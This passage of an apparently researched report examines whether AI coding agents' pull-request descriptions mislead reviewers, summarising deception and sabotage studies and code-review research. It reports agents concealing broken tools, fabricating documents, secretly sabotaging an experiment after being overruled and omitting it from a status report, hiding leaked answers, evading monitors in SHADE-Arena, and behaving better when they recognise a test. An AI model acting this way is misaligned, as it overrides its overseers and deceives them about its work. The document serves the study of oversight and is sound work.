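| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.2% | 28.0% | 7.1% | 66.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.1% | 27.3% | 4.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4.3% | 21.9% | 23.8% | 80.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2.2% | 10.7% | 4.9% | 27.1% |

Every model was more deceptive in the induced version than in the neutral one. On coding, the average deception rate rose from about 10% to 37%. A low rate in the neutral version did not reliably mean a low rate in the induced one. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, had the lowest neutral rate on coding but a higher induced rate than four of the other models.

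Xu and colleagues designed the coding tasks mainly to see whether agents exploit the tests, for instance by producing code that appears to succeed without meeting the specification, so the coding figures are not rates of false summaries. An agent could exploit the tests and write very little about it. This may explain why Opus 5 did well in Anthropic's audit of misleading statements but so badly on these tasks. The tool tasks are closer to work reports, since they test whether an agent makes up results, hides a failure or claims evidence it doesn't have. Opus 5's induced rate on the tool tasks was 36%, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

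Some of the increase may also come from obedience. If a department tells an agent to preserve a conclusion and the agent hides contrary evidence, it is arguably doing what it was asked, but it still misleads whoever reads the result. Code reviewers could face a similar problem when a hurried developer tells an agent to get a pull request approved today.

The judge agreed with human annotators on 97 of 100 sampled cases, each labelled by five annotators. The disagreements mostly concerned implicit concealment, where the judge was more sensitive than the humans. An error rate of around 3% matters little for a rise from 1.6% to 31.7%, but it is larger than the lowest neutral rates, so the difference between 1.6% and 2.2% is not meaningful. The judge is a Claude model, but favouritism is unlikely to explain the ranking on coding, where Claude models have the two highest rates.

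A follow-up experiment suggests that an obviously staged test can make a model look more honest. Xu and colleagues gave Opus 5 tool tasks with an ordinary incentive to finish the job, then added pressure, conflict and opportunity one after another. With only the incentive, the model deceived in 58.7% of cases and refused in 24.2%. With all four conditions, deception fell to 19.3% and refusals rose to 57.0%. Many of the responses contained safety warnings, so the model had probably recognized that something was wrong. The experiment covers one model and one order of conditions, but it suggests that adding pressure to a test may not reveal a model's worst behavior.

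### Broken tools

An earlier benchmark found high rates without adding any incentive. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks that they couldn't complete as instructed, because a tool was broken or missing or a file lacked the necessary information. The users' instructions were harmless and didn't encourage lying. Guo and colleagues speak of "upward deception", by analogy with an employee who hides bad news from a manager, and define it as

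Φ(report, goal) > Φ(trajectory, goal)

Here Φ is 1 if the task looks successful and 0 if it doesn't. The condition holds only when the report makes a failed task look successful. The formula doesn't account for what the agent knew, but in the tasks with broken tools, the agent received error messages that contradicted such a report.

When the file-reading tool was broken, Kimi K2 gave an answer without reporting the failure in 97.5% of tasks. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate, 27.5%. In another set of tasks, the requested file was unreadable, but a readable file with a related name was in the same folder. GLM-4.5 used the substitute without saying so 90% of the time. Some agents that couldn't download a document wrote one themselves and saved it as if it were the original.

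The tasks involved files and searches rather than code, and newer models have replaced most of those tested, so the rates are weak evidence about coding agents in late 2026. Guo and colleagues also found that strict output formats made the behaviour much more frequent, and this may still apply to newer models. An agent that must answer A, B, C or D has no obvious place to report that the file wouldn't open. A PR template with headings for "Changes" and "Testing" but none for problems might have a similar effect, although Guo and colleagues didn't test one. In their tests, changing the prompt to prevent deception reduced it only to a limited extent.

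### Sabotage and the agent's own account

In the tests so far, agents mostly covered up failures. A sabotage evaluation tests whether a model will, or can, do hidden harmful work during an ordinary task, such as planting a backdoor (a secret way into a program). These evaluations usually score whether the model did the harmful work and whether anyone noticed. For code review, it matters just as much whether the agent's own report mentioned the harmful work.

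*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario that records whether an agent discloses sabotage. In a fictional AI lab, the agent helps run an experiment that would remove some of a model's ability to describe its own internal states. The agent has objected out of concern for the model's welfare, but the project's lead has overruled it and restricted where it can post. The experiment is about to start.

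In the main example, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly changed the run so that the experiment would have no effect. It then reported in a posted status summary that the run had completed successfully without operational errors, and did not mention the change. The run had finished without errors, so the summary misled mainly by omission. The rename-only description misled in the same way, but much more was at stake here, because the team would have gone on to use the resulting model believing that the experiment had worked.

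The evidence that this omission was deliberate is unusually good. Gemini had made the change itself, and in its reasoning before the post, it considered whether to mention the change and decided not to. When the lead then asked specific questions, including whether the summary had left out any local changes, Gemini admitted what it had done. It later said that it had "actively hid" its actions.

Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models, and GPT-5.5 sorted the outcomes.

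| Model | Runs | Hidden intervention | Disclosed intervention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 11 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| Ten other models together | 200 | 0 | About 70 |

In the other runs, the models complied or refused. Some interventions were disclosed, such as when a model paused the experiment or altered its files without permission and told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed interventions in 13 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11 and GPT-5.5 in 7. A team wouldn't want its agent to overrule it, but the team can quickly reverse a change it knows about. The agents hid 12 of roughly 100 interventions, and 11 of those 12 came from one model.

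The table is not a ranking of models by honesty. Lynch and colleagues were searching for striking failures, and they refined this scenario using a few models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A different story might have led another model to hide its actions. Twenty runs are also too few to rule much out. For a model with no hidden interventions in 20 runs, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method, which the study uses) is

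1.96² / (20 + 1.96²) ≈ 16%.

So the results for any one of the ten models are compatible with hidden sabotage in as many as one run in six.

### Volunteering a fact and admitting it

Gemini's answer to the lead suggests that a model may disclose something when asked that it wouldn't otherwise mention. Anthropic tested this more systematically by having Claude models work on problems using the company's internal data and making leaked answers easy to come across. The researchers then checked whether models that had seen a leaked answer disclosed this in their final summaries, and whether they did so when asked in a follow-up message.

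Anthropic found that the models confessed in the vast majority of cases after the follow-up, but only Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 proactively flagged the leak without being instructed to report such things. Even when the prompt explicitly asked for such reports, Mythos 5 failed to report a leak in about 25% of episodes.

Anthropic gave the models a clearer rule by telling them that using leaked answers was "cheating", which made all of them less likely to mention doing so in their final explanation. The finding is about leaked answers, not code changes, but a company that writes strict rules for its coding agents might want to check whether those rules make the agents less likely to report violations in their summaries.

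### Ability and inclination

Nobody told Gemini to sabotage anything, so its behaviour is evidence that it is inclined to do so, at least in one contrived setting. Many sabotage evaluations instead measure whether a model is able to. In SHADE-Arena, which Anthropic uses regularly, the agent is told to complete both an ordinary task and a harmful one without arousing suspicion. A monitor model reads the agent's whole trajectory and scores how suspicious it looks. The agent succeeds if it completes the harmful task and the score stays below a threshold.

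According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 succeeded in just over 1% of attempts when the monitor could see its reasoning and in 12% when it could not. These figures don't measure whether Opus 4.8 would sabotage a project of its own accord. They aren't pure measures of ability either, because a model that declines the harmful task more often will have a lower success rate even if it is just as capable. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 attempted the task in roughly a third of runs, compared with about 90% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

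The 1% is also not the chance that sabotage would get past a code reviewer, because the monitor reads every step the agent took, including its reasoning, while a reviewer may have only the diff and the agent's description. The test doesn't score the agent's closing report separately. Agents may also be getting better at avoiding detection. Anthropic ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

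### Models that recognize a test

All of these results apply to real work only if models behave much the same way in tests. That is now harder to assume, because newer models often seem to detect when they are being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model appears to distinguish tests from real use internally most of the time, although Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

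For more recent models, Anthropic has estimated how often recognising a test influences a model's decision in its simulated investigations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the figures. A judge connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little or nothing about how the choices changed. If a model discloses more because it suspects a test, the published results would be too favourable, but the 43% alone doesn't show that this is happening.

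Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes hid its intervention even when it suspected that the sabotage scenario was a test. It remarked that the scenario might be a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more often than any other model. Lynch and colleagues found that it hid its intervention in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but there are too few runs to show a difference. Gemini may have treated the scenario as a story and played the saboteur, in which case it might act differently in a real lab. Lynch and colleagues chose a main example in which Gemini didn't mention a test, but a model can recognize one without saying so.

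A small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 gives more direct evidence. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes giving the model a task that offered an easy way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% with an added line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative and reports this comparison for only one task. If the result holds more widely, a low rate of misconduct in a recognizable test is weak evidence of how the model behaves when nobody mentions a test.

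The same post describes how Fable 5.2's account of its own code misled a human reader. An automatic grader had flagged some of the model's solutions as cheating. peralice skimmed them, read the model's explanations, and concluded that the grader must be faulty. A closer look showed that the numbers in the code differed slightly from those the model had described, and that the difference materially changed what the code did.

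## How much do human reviewers depend on the description?

Most of the agent-written pull requests that researchers have counted received no human comments, so the description may often have had no human reviewer to mislead. Experienced reviewers typically find out what a change is for before they inspect the code, and the description is an obvious place to look. Reviewers say they rely on the description less when an AI wrote the change, but the studies of real projects can't show how often anyone approves a change without reading the diff.

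### Does a human review the change at all?

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted review comments on 33,596 agent-written pull requests, the same AIDev set that Gong and colleagues started from. It found no recorded review on 61.38% of them and human participation on only 15.9%. AI reviewers alone handled the rest.

These figures look alarming until one compares them with human-written requests. Duma and colleagues did this for projects that had both kinds.

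| | Agent-written, all projects | Agent-written, shared projects | Human-written, shared projects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Comments from AI agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| A human took part | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the shared projects, humans took part in review about equally often whether an agent or a person had written the code. The low overall figure comes from the other projects, where humans took part in only about 10% of agent-written requests. Duma and colleagues didn't control for the size or difficulty of changes, but the comparison gives little reason to think reviewers ignore a request because an agent wrote it.

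In the shared projects, 26% of human comments on agent-written requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as "@coderabbit fix lint failure", compared with 1.6% on human-written ones. Someone could write such an instruction after reading the code closely or after seeing only a failed check.

Among requests with human participation, an AI reviewer had also commented on 81% of the agent-written ones and 46% of the human-written ones. In those cases, the human has a second AI-written account of the change to rely on, besides the description.

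### What the record misses

A maintainer can read every line of a change and merge it without writing anything. Duma and colleagues count such a pull request as unreviewed because they cannot distinguish it from one that nobody read. The person who gave the agent its task may also have checked the code before the pull request was opened.

The count may also miss some reviews that left a trace. Watanabe and colleagues list three sets of AIDev records for the same number of pull requests: 39,122 comments, 28,875 reviews and 26,868 review comments. Duma and colleagues' total is also 39,122, which suggests that they used only the first set. If so, they would have missed anyone who commented only on particular lines of the diff. Watanabe and colleagues combined all three sets, removed bots and empty records, and were left with comments on 7,408 requests, or 22%. The empty records presumably included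 approvals without text, so even 22% may be too low.

A recorded comment is also weak evidence that someone read the code. Duma and colleagues' category of "human review" includes "lgtm" (looks good to me), "thanks" and notices that a request has been merged. They tried to separate these from substantive feedback but gave up because the boundary was too unclear. Humans therefore probably at least looked at more than a fifth of agent-written requests, and possibly a much larger share, but these records don't show how many of those people opened the diff.

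### How reviewers use a description

The most direct evidence comes from *Code Review Comprehension* (Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues, 2025), an observational study of ten experienced reviewers who thought aloud while reviewing 25 changes from their own queues. The changes ranged from 2 to 34,520 lines. The reviewers typically began by building context, then inspected the code by reading it, testing it and following the discussion. They formed an idea of the solution they expected and compared the actual code with it.

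So a description can matter even to someone who reads the diff. In the session-timeout example, a reviewer who expects only a rename might skim past the line with `1440`, or might notice it because it doesn't fit. Gonçalves and colleagues didn't test misleading descriptions, so we can't tell from their observations which is more common.

These were also unusually good reviewers. The researchers looked for people who came recommended or had long experience, and the group approved only 5 of the 25 changes outright. One reviewer admitted that being watched had probably made them more thorough. A tired reviewer may well stop after the context-building stage.

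Bouraffa and Zaidman (2025), in *Not One to Rule Them All*, looked for traces of the same habits in 23,241 pull requests from 100 popular projects. GitHub lists files alphabetically, but on 44.6% of the requests reviewers commented in some other order. In 17.6% of those cases, or about 8% of all the requests, they commented first on the files most similar to the title and description and worked down to the least similar. Some of these reviewers may have used the description as a guide, but the files that resemble it most are often the main files of the change, which a reviewer might go to first anyway. Reviewers may also have read the files in a different order from the one they commented in.

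Developers say that descriptions are useful. Pirouzkhah and colleagues surveyed 64 developers and got 57 valid responses. Of these developers, 60% called descriptions very or extremely important in the requests they had reviewed, and only 3% called them not important at all. Respondents said that a description helps them understand the change, find the relevant parts of the code and review faster, and that it leaves a record for later. They most consistently valued three of the eight elements that guides recommend: the purpose, the reason for the change and links to issues.

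Reviewers have long had to work without good descriptions. Pirouzkhah and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 34% of pull requests had no description. In their own survey, only 54% of developers said that most of the pull requests they received had one, and only about half of those descriptions were good. Reviewers who often find no description have to read the code. Agents write a fluent description nearly every time, so reviewers could find it easier to depend on descriptions than when humans wrote them.

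### Do better descriptions get changes merged?

Pirouzkhah and colleagues also tested whether the recommended elements predict what happens to a pull request. They used about 80,000 pull requests from 156 GitHub projects, each reviewed by someone other than its author. A language model, Llama 3.1-70B, marked which elements each description contained. The researchers fitted regressions that controlled for things like the size of the change and the author's experience.

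Most of the elements made little difference, but two predicted merging: an explanation of the code (adjusted odds ratio 1.21) and a statement of what kind of feedback the author wanted (1.72). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 70% of requests without a feedback statement are merged, their odds are 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.33. Multiplying by 1.72 gives about 4.0, or a merge rate of 80% for requests with a feedback statement. The same calculation for a code explanation gives 74%. Pirouzkhah and colleagues write that requests with a feedback statement are "64-72% more likely" to be merged, which overstates the effect unless merging is rare.

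Requests with a feedback statement also drew more comments and stayed open longer. If reviewers were reading the description instead of reviewing the code, one would expect fewer comments and for requests to close sooner. All the elements of the description together explained only 0.6% of the variation in merge decisions before the researchers added controls.

This evidence has two important gaps. The researchers dropped the reason for a change, an element developers value highly, because only 30% of the model's positive labels for it were right. The data also ends in 2019, before there were many AI-written descriptions.

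Watanabe and colleagues measured features of agent-written descriptions, such as length, headings, lists and polite phrases, and compared the agents' styles with what happened to their requests.

| Agent | Style of description | Merged | Median time to close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Codex | Many headings and lists | 82.6% | 0.02 hours |
| Cursor | Mostly plain text, polite | 65.2% | 0.90 hours |
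| Claude Code | Long, with emojis | 59.0% | 1.95 hours |
| Devin | Few headings, standard-format titles | 53.8% | 8.91 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | Long, with many blocks of code | 43.0% | 13.0 hours |

Watanabe and colleagues conclude that more structured descriptions go with faster responses and shorter completion times. The evidence comes mainly from Codex, which also made smaller changes in fewer commits. Cursor's plain-text descriptions drew the highest share of negative comments, but its pull requests had the second-highest merge rate. The choice of agent explained less than 2% of the variation in the time to a reviewer's first comment. The researchers acknowledge that simpler changes or better code could explain the pattern, which would be hard to rule out with only five agents to compare.

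Good commit messages don't seem to help much either. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) classified the 2,823 commit messages in 675 security-related pull requests written by AI agents. A good message had to explain both what changed and why. Oddly, 45.6% of good messages belonged to merged requests, compared with 58.0% of poor ones.

Two agents account for most of the difference in merge rates between good and poor messages, so we can't conclude that reviewers dislike good ones. Projects merged most of Codex's requests even though its messages were mostly poor, and they merged few of the requests containing Devin's good messages, which were most of what it wrote. Without those two agents, the rates are nearly equal, at 47.9% for good messages and 49.8% for poor ones. The researchers also counted messages individually, so a request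 with thirty commits counts thirty times.

### An early experiment with generated descriptions

In 2023 GitHub gave a limited number of projects access to Copilot for Pull Requests. A developer put a marker in the description, and GPT-4 replaced it with a summary, a list of changes with links to the code, or a poem. *Generative AI for Pull Request Descriptions* (Xiao, Hata and colleagues, 2024) compared 18,256 pull requests that contained this text with 54,188 that didn't, all from the same group of projects.

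Projects merged 84% of the requests with generated text and 71% of the others. After weighting the two groups to make them more alike, Xiao and colleagues estimated that the tool cut review time (how long a request stayed open) by 19.3 hours on average and made merging 1.57 times as likely. But developers chose when to use the tool. If they tended to use it on finished, straightforward work, those requests would have done better with any description, and weighting can correct only for differences that the researchers recorded.

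Edit histories give some indication of how much developers relied on the generated text. Xiao and colleagues identified 311 of 17,177 closed requests (about 2%) in which someone had edited what the model wrote. The true share may be higher, because the researchers excluded around 3,200 requests in which developers had the model regenerate the text. Developers who edited the text often deleted part of it. Others added material from a project's template or links to related pages.

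In the great majority of cases, reviewers received the summary exactly as the model wrote it. The summaries may have been good enough to leave unchanged, or the developers may have barely read them. Xiao and colleagues didn't check the summaries against the code, so we can't tell which from their study.

### Why these correlations can't reveal a skipped diff

A link between good descriptions and merging doesn't show that reviewers rely on the description, because the same link would appear even if no reviewer read one.

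Suppose half of all authors are careful. They write a good description 90% of the time and good code 90% of the time, independently of each other. The other half write a good description 30% of the time and good code 50% of the time. Reviewers ignore the description completely and merge a request whenever the code is good. The merge rates would be

good description: (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.48 / 0.60 = 80%

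poor description: (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.22 / 0.40 = 55%

The 25-point gap comes entirely from careful people tending to do both things well. The low merge rate of agents' requests with mismatched descriptions has the same problem.

The absence of a link is no more informative. If reviewers read only the description and agents always wrote a convincing one, reviewers would approve everything, and a researcher who compared slightly better descriptions with slightly worse ones would find no effect. So Rabbi and colleagues' finding no effect doesn't show that reviewers were reading the code.

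All of these studies also measure whether a description is complete, tidy or well structured, but not whether it is true.

### What reviewers say about AI-written changes

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Each person answered the same questions about human-written and AI-written requests. Of these practitioners, 64.9% reported lower initial trust in the AI-written ones, 24.3% the same trust and 10.9% higher trust.

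| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| **What most often counts as enough evidence to approve** | | |
| My own reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests that cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| An explanation | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| **What I do about a doubt I can't resolve in time** | | |
| Block approval until it is resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |
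| Approve and document the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

The question about doubt concerned a common situation, in which part of a change is probably correct but the reviewer has no time to verify it. More than twice as many people said they would block the change if AI had written it.

The answers about explanations are the most direct evidence on dependence. Few respondents said an explanation was what usually satisfied them, even for human-written requests. The drop to 8.8% isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the wording also changed, from the author's explanation to an explanation from the person who prompted the AI or from the PR description. Respondents could pick only one answer, so someone who chose "my own reasoning" may still rely heavily on the description.

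Rahman and colleagues also asked people to rank eight review activities by how much time they take. For human-written requests, understanding the intent from the description ranked first, with a mean rank of 2.98. For AI-written requests, it fell to fourth, at 4.01, behind reasoning about the logic, checking the tests and inspecting the surrounding code. Running the code moved up from 5.98 to 4.91. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." The ranks are relative, so they don't show that anyone spends more minutes on the code.

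But reviewers still want an explanation. When asked what they would most like to receive with an AI-written request, 47.7% chose a clear statement of intent and constraints. This was still the most popular choice, though down from 70.3% for human-written requests.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports answers to other questions from the same survey, so it isn't independent confirmation. Rahman and colleagues found that 56.9% of respondents want a clear description or intent before they start reviewing an AI-written request. The most common reason to postpone or skip one was a vague or generic AI-written description, chosen by 64.9% (the figure for lower trust is the same by coincidence). Skipping these requests is a sensible way to save time, but it only tests whether the description is clear. A request with a specific, confident and false description would pass, while one in which the agent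 says it isn't sure what its change does might not.

Respondents also rated how willing they would be to accept various kinds of change without further explanation if the automated checks passed. The gap between human-written and AI-written changes was largest for refactoring that claims not to change behaviour. 52.3% said they were likely or very likely to accept such a claim for human-written changes, compared with 19.7% for AI-written ones. Being strict here seems sensible, because the mismatches that Gong and colleagues found in refactoring often involved understated scope.

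### Does behaviour match the caution?

Some of the contrast between the two columns could come from the survey itself. People always saw the question about human-written requests first, with the AI version on the same page, which encourages them to answer the two differently. The researchers treat the gaps in willingness to accept a change as upper limits on the effect of AI authorship. It's also easy for people to say they would block a doubtful change when no colleague is waiting for it.

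The answers don't fit together perfectly either. For AI-written changes, respondents put much more weight on their own reasoning, but fewer said they check difficult logic by mentally simulating it (46.2%, compared with 56.4% for human-written changes). More said they run or inspect the tests (65.0%, compared with 52.1%). On average, they chose about three ways of checking difficult logic in both cases. Taken at face value, the answers suggest that respondents review AI-written changes differently, but not clearly more thoroughly.

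Evidence from real projects is mixed on whether reviewers are more cautious about agents' work. Duma and colleagues found practically equal human participation in the shared projects, whereas much more cautious reviewers might be expected to comment more often on agents' work. A study by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found that humans went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code. Controlled experiments that change only whether the code is labeled as human or AI have also had mixed results.

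The security-related requests that Rabbi and colleagues studied provide a rough check on what gets through review. They ran Semgrep, a tool that searches code for known kinds of weakness, on each request before and after the change. Their figures imply that 51 of the 354 merged requests (14%) introduced at least one new warning, compared with 29 of the 219 rejected ones (13%). If reviewers had been finding these weaknesses and rejecting the changes, new warnings should have been clearly more common among the rejected requests. Many Semgrep warnings are harmless, and reviewers might have seen some and judged them unimportant. Still, one would expect a larger difference if 44% of reviewers block a change whenever they have an unresolved doubt and also notice the weaknesses.

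The survey and the project records may also describe different people. Rahman and colleagues recruited many respondents by writing to reviewers and other developers in established open-source projects, and those who answered were interested enough to complete a long questionnaire. The requests that close within a minute or so probably come mostly from developers working with their own agents. Both sources could therefore be accurate, with careful reviewers in some projects and almost no review in others.

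Workload may also keep reviewers from checking changes as carefully as they intend to. In the survey, 77.8% of respondents said they had more requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Reviewers with a growing queue have to decide which changes deserve close attention, and the description is usually the first information they have.

Reviewers report being much more cautious about some kinds of change than others. When the checks pass, only 5.4% say they would readily accept an AI-written change to login or other security-sensitive code without more explanation, but 73.6% would accept a low-risk cleanup. A reviewer who knew about the 24-hour session timeout would probably treat it as security-sensitive. The description "Rename `check_session` to `is_session_valid`" makes the change look like a cleanup, so a reviewer could approve it without breaking their own rules.

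## Do reviewers catch errors when AI-written guidance points them elsewhere?

Reviewers mostly don't catch these errors, judging by the closest controlled experiment. Developers who started from an AI-written review commented mainly on the lines it mentioned and found few of the planted problems it had missed. However, they found about as many planted problems in total as developers working alone. They were also reading a review of the code rather than a description of a change. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives reviewers a false PR description and counts what they miss.

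### Starting from an AI-written review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 developers to review small Java or Python programs, such as a maze generator and a to-do list. All but one were working as professional developers, and they had 11 years of programming experience on average. The researchers had planted 48 problems across 12 programs of 75 to 528 lines. These included duplicated code, comments that didn't match the code, and logic errors. Each developer was asked for three reviews, one under each of these conditions:

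- **No AI review.** The developer worked alone.
- **GPT-4's review.** The developer received a review by GPT-4 and could keep, edit, delete or add comments.
- **Complete review.** The researchers wrote comments on every planted problem, had GPT-4 rephrase them, and told the developer that a tool had generated them.

The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 per condition.

| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
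| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issues reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes spent (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's review led developers to report more issues, but the additional ones were mostly minor. On a severity scale of 1 to 3, two outside developers rated the planted problems 2.2 on average and the other issues GPT-4 raised 1.6. GPT-4 also missed some serious problems, including code in one program that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16. Like the `1440` in the session-timeout example, this was a single wrong number in code that otherwise looked normal.

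The AI reviews saved no time. Developers in the table took longer with them, although the differences could be due to chance. Even developers given a complete and correct review had to read its comments and check them against the code. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024), a field study at the appliance maker Beko, similarly found that the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the company adopted an AI reviewer. The trend varied between projects, and other changes at the company could have contributed.

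GPT-4's reviews mentioned 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who were given these reviews kept most of the comments, and their final reviews covered a median of 50%. This suggests that the developers found about one in seven of the problems GPT-4 had missed (8 of 58 percentage points), though comparing a mean with a median gives only a rough estimate. Developers without an AI review found half of all the planted problems. Tufano and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI review first had biased the developers.

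The problems that GPT-4 missed may have been harder for anyone to find, which could also explain part of this gap. To separate the two explanations, one would have to check how often the unaided developers found those same problems.

The equal totals are also less certain than they look. In the researchers' regression, the coefficient for GPT-4's review was −0.004 with a standard error of 0.351. That gives an odds ratio of 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval of

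e^(−0.004 ± 1.96 × 0.351) ≈ 0.50 to 1.98.

So GPT-4's review could have halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted problem, and an experiment of this size might not have detected the change.

A misleading PR description could do more harm than these reviews did. GPT-4 pointed to real problems, which made up for the ones that developers no longer found themselves. The description "Rename `check_session` to `is_session_valid`" directs attention to the rename without pointing to any problem that would make up for a missed `1440`. On the other hand, reviewers may be less inclined to stop looking after reading a description, because unlike a review, it doesn't imply that someone has already looked for problems. The developers in the experiment were also reading whole programs, and a wrong number should be easier to spot in a diff of a few lines, though perhaps not in a diff of a few thousand.

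Two older experiments that Tufano and colleagues summarize also show that what reviewers see first affects what they find. Spadini and colleagues showed existing review comments to some of their 85 participants. The comments helped them find particular types of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked. Fregnan and colleagues, in *First Come First Served* (2022), varied only the order of the files in a code change. Their 106 participants were more likely to find a bug if it was in a file they inspected early. A description that names the important files could plausibly have a similar effect, making reviewers more likely to find bugs in those files and less likely to find bugs elsewhere.

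### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. This bias can lead to errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because an automated aid didn't flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on the aid's wrong advice.

These terms describe the reader's mistake, so an error of omission differs from an omission in a summary, though the two often occur together. A reviewer who reads the rename-only description and skims past `1440` makes an error of omission. One who reads "Adds tests" and approves the new timeout because of tests that don't exist makes an error of commission.

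The report cites evidence of automation bias from aviation, monitoring tasks and medical diagnosis, and adds that the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is. It also cites *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a large experiment on correcting AI suggestions in which 2,784 crowd workers copied greenhouse gas figures from ten tables in company reports. Each table came with suggested answers that the workers believed were AI-generated. The researchers had prepared these by hand and planted four types of error, modelled on mistakes language models had made on the same task. Experts had already worked out the correct figures, so the researchers could tell which errors the workers left in place.

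The researchers randomly assigned workers to eight versions of the task. Workers were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had expressed favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier.

The result on effort probably carries over to code review, where approving a change takes a click, while objecting means writing a comment, waiting for an answer and perhaps arguing about it. An agent may reply faster than a colleague, but the reviewer then has another version to read. The planted errors resemble false claims more than omissions, because workers saw a specific wrong answer next to a table containing the correct figure. Similarly, a reviewer who reads "Adds tests" can check that claim against the list of changed files in another tab.

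The effect may be smaller for professional reviewers, who have more at stake than crowd workers. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that didn't. Five of the nine had used crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did something like their normal work, and all four studies that found no bias had tested such experts. The effect is therefore probably weaker in an experienced reviewer who knows the code. A developer approving an agent's work in an unfamiliar part of the project, with a long queue waiting, may be more susceptible.

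### Accepting a wrong revision

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh, Sovrano and colleagues tested errors of commission in code review. Their 385 participants reviewed a change and accepted or rejected a proposed revision to it. GitHub shows such revisions next to the code, and a developer can accept one with a single click. Some participants saw simple code and others saw complex code, with a label attributing the revision to a human or an AI. The researchers called accepting a wrong revision over-compliance and rejecting a correct one under-compliance.

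Participants accepted wrong revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The labels had no statistically supported effect, either on acceptance or on the effect of complexity.

Participants in this experiment did reviewers' real task, but the misleading item was the code itself. They could see everything they needed to reject a wrong revision, and no text described it falsely. The experiment therefore didn't measure how much a false description would further mislead reviewers. The result does suggest that a false description would be most dangerous when the code is hard to follow, because reviewers then have more reason to rely on the text.

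It also gives some support to the idea that the weak-link risk is higher if wrong summaries cluster in complicated changes.

### Does an AI label make reviewers look harder?

Reviewers say they trust AI-written changes less, which might lead them to check a change more carefully when they know an AI wrote it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an eye tracker. Thirty-two practitioners from 20 organizations each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. Humans had written all the code, but in two of the files a header marked one or two segments as the output of "CodeForgeAI", a fictional tool, and gave the date and the prompt. Each segment carried the label for only some participants, so the researchers could compare how people read the same code with and without it.

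Participants looked at labelled code for longer. They spent about 5 extra seconds on a six-line segment that normally took 15 seconds, and about 15 extra seconds (60% more) on a more complex 25-line segment. The label made little difference to the time they spent on very short segments.

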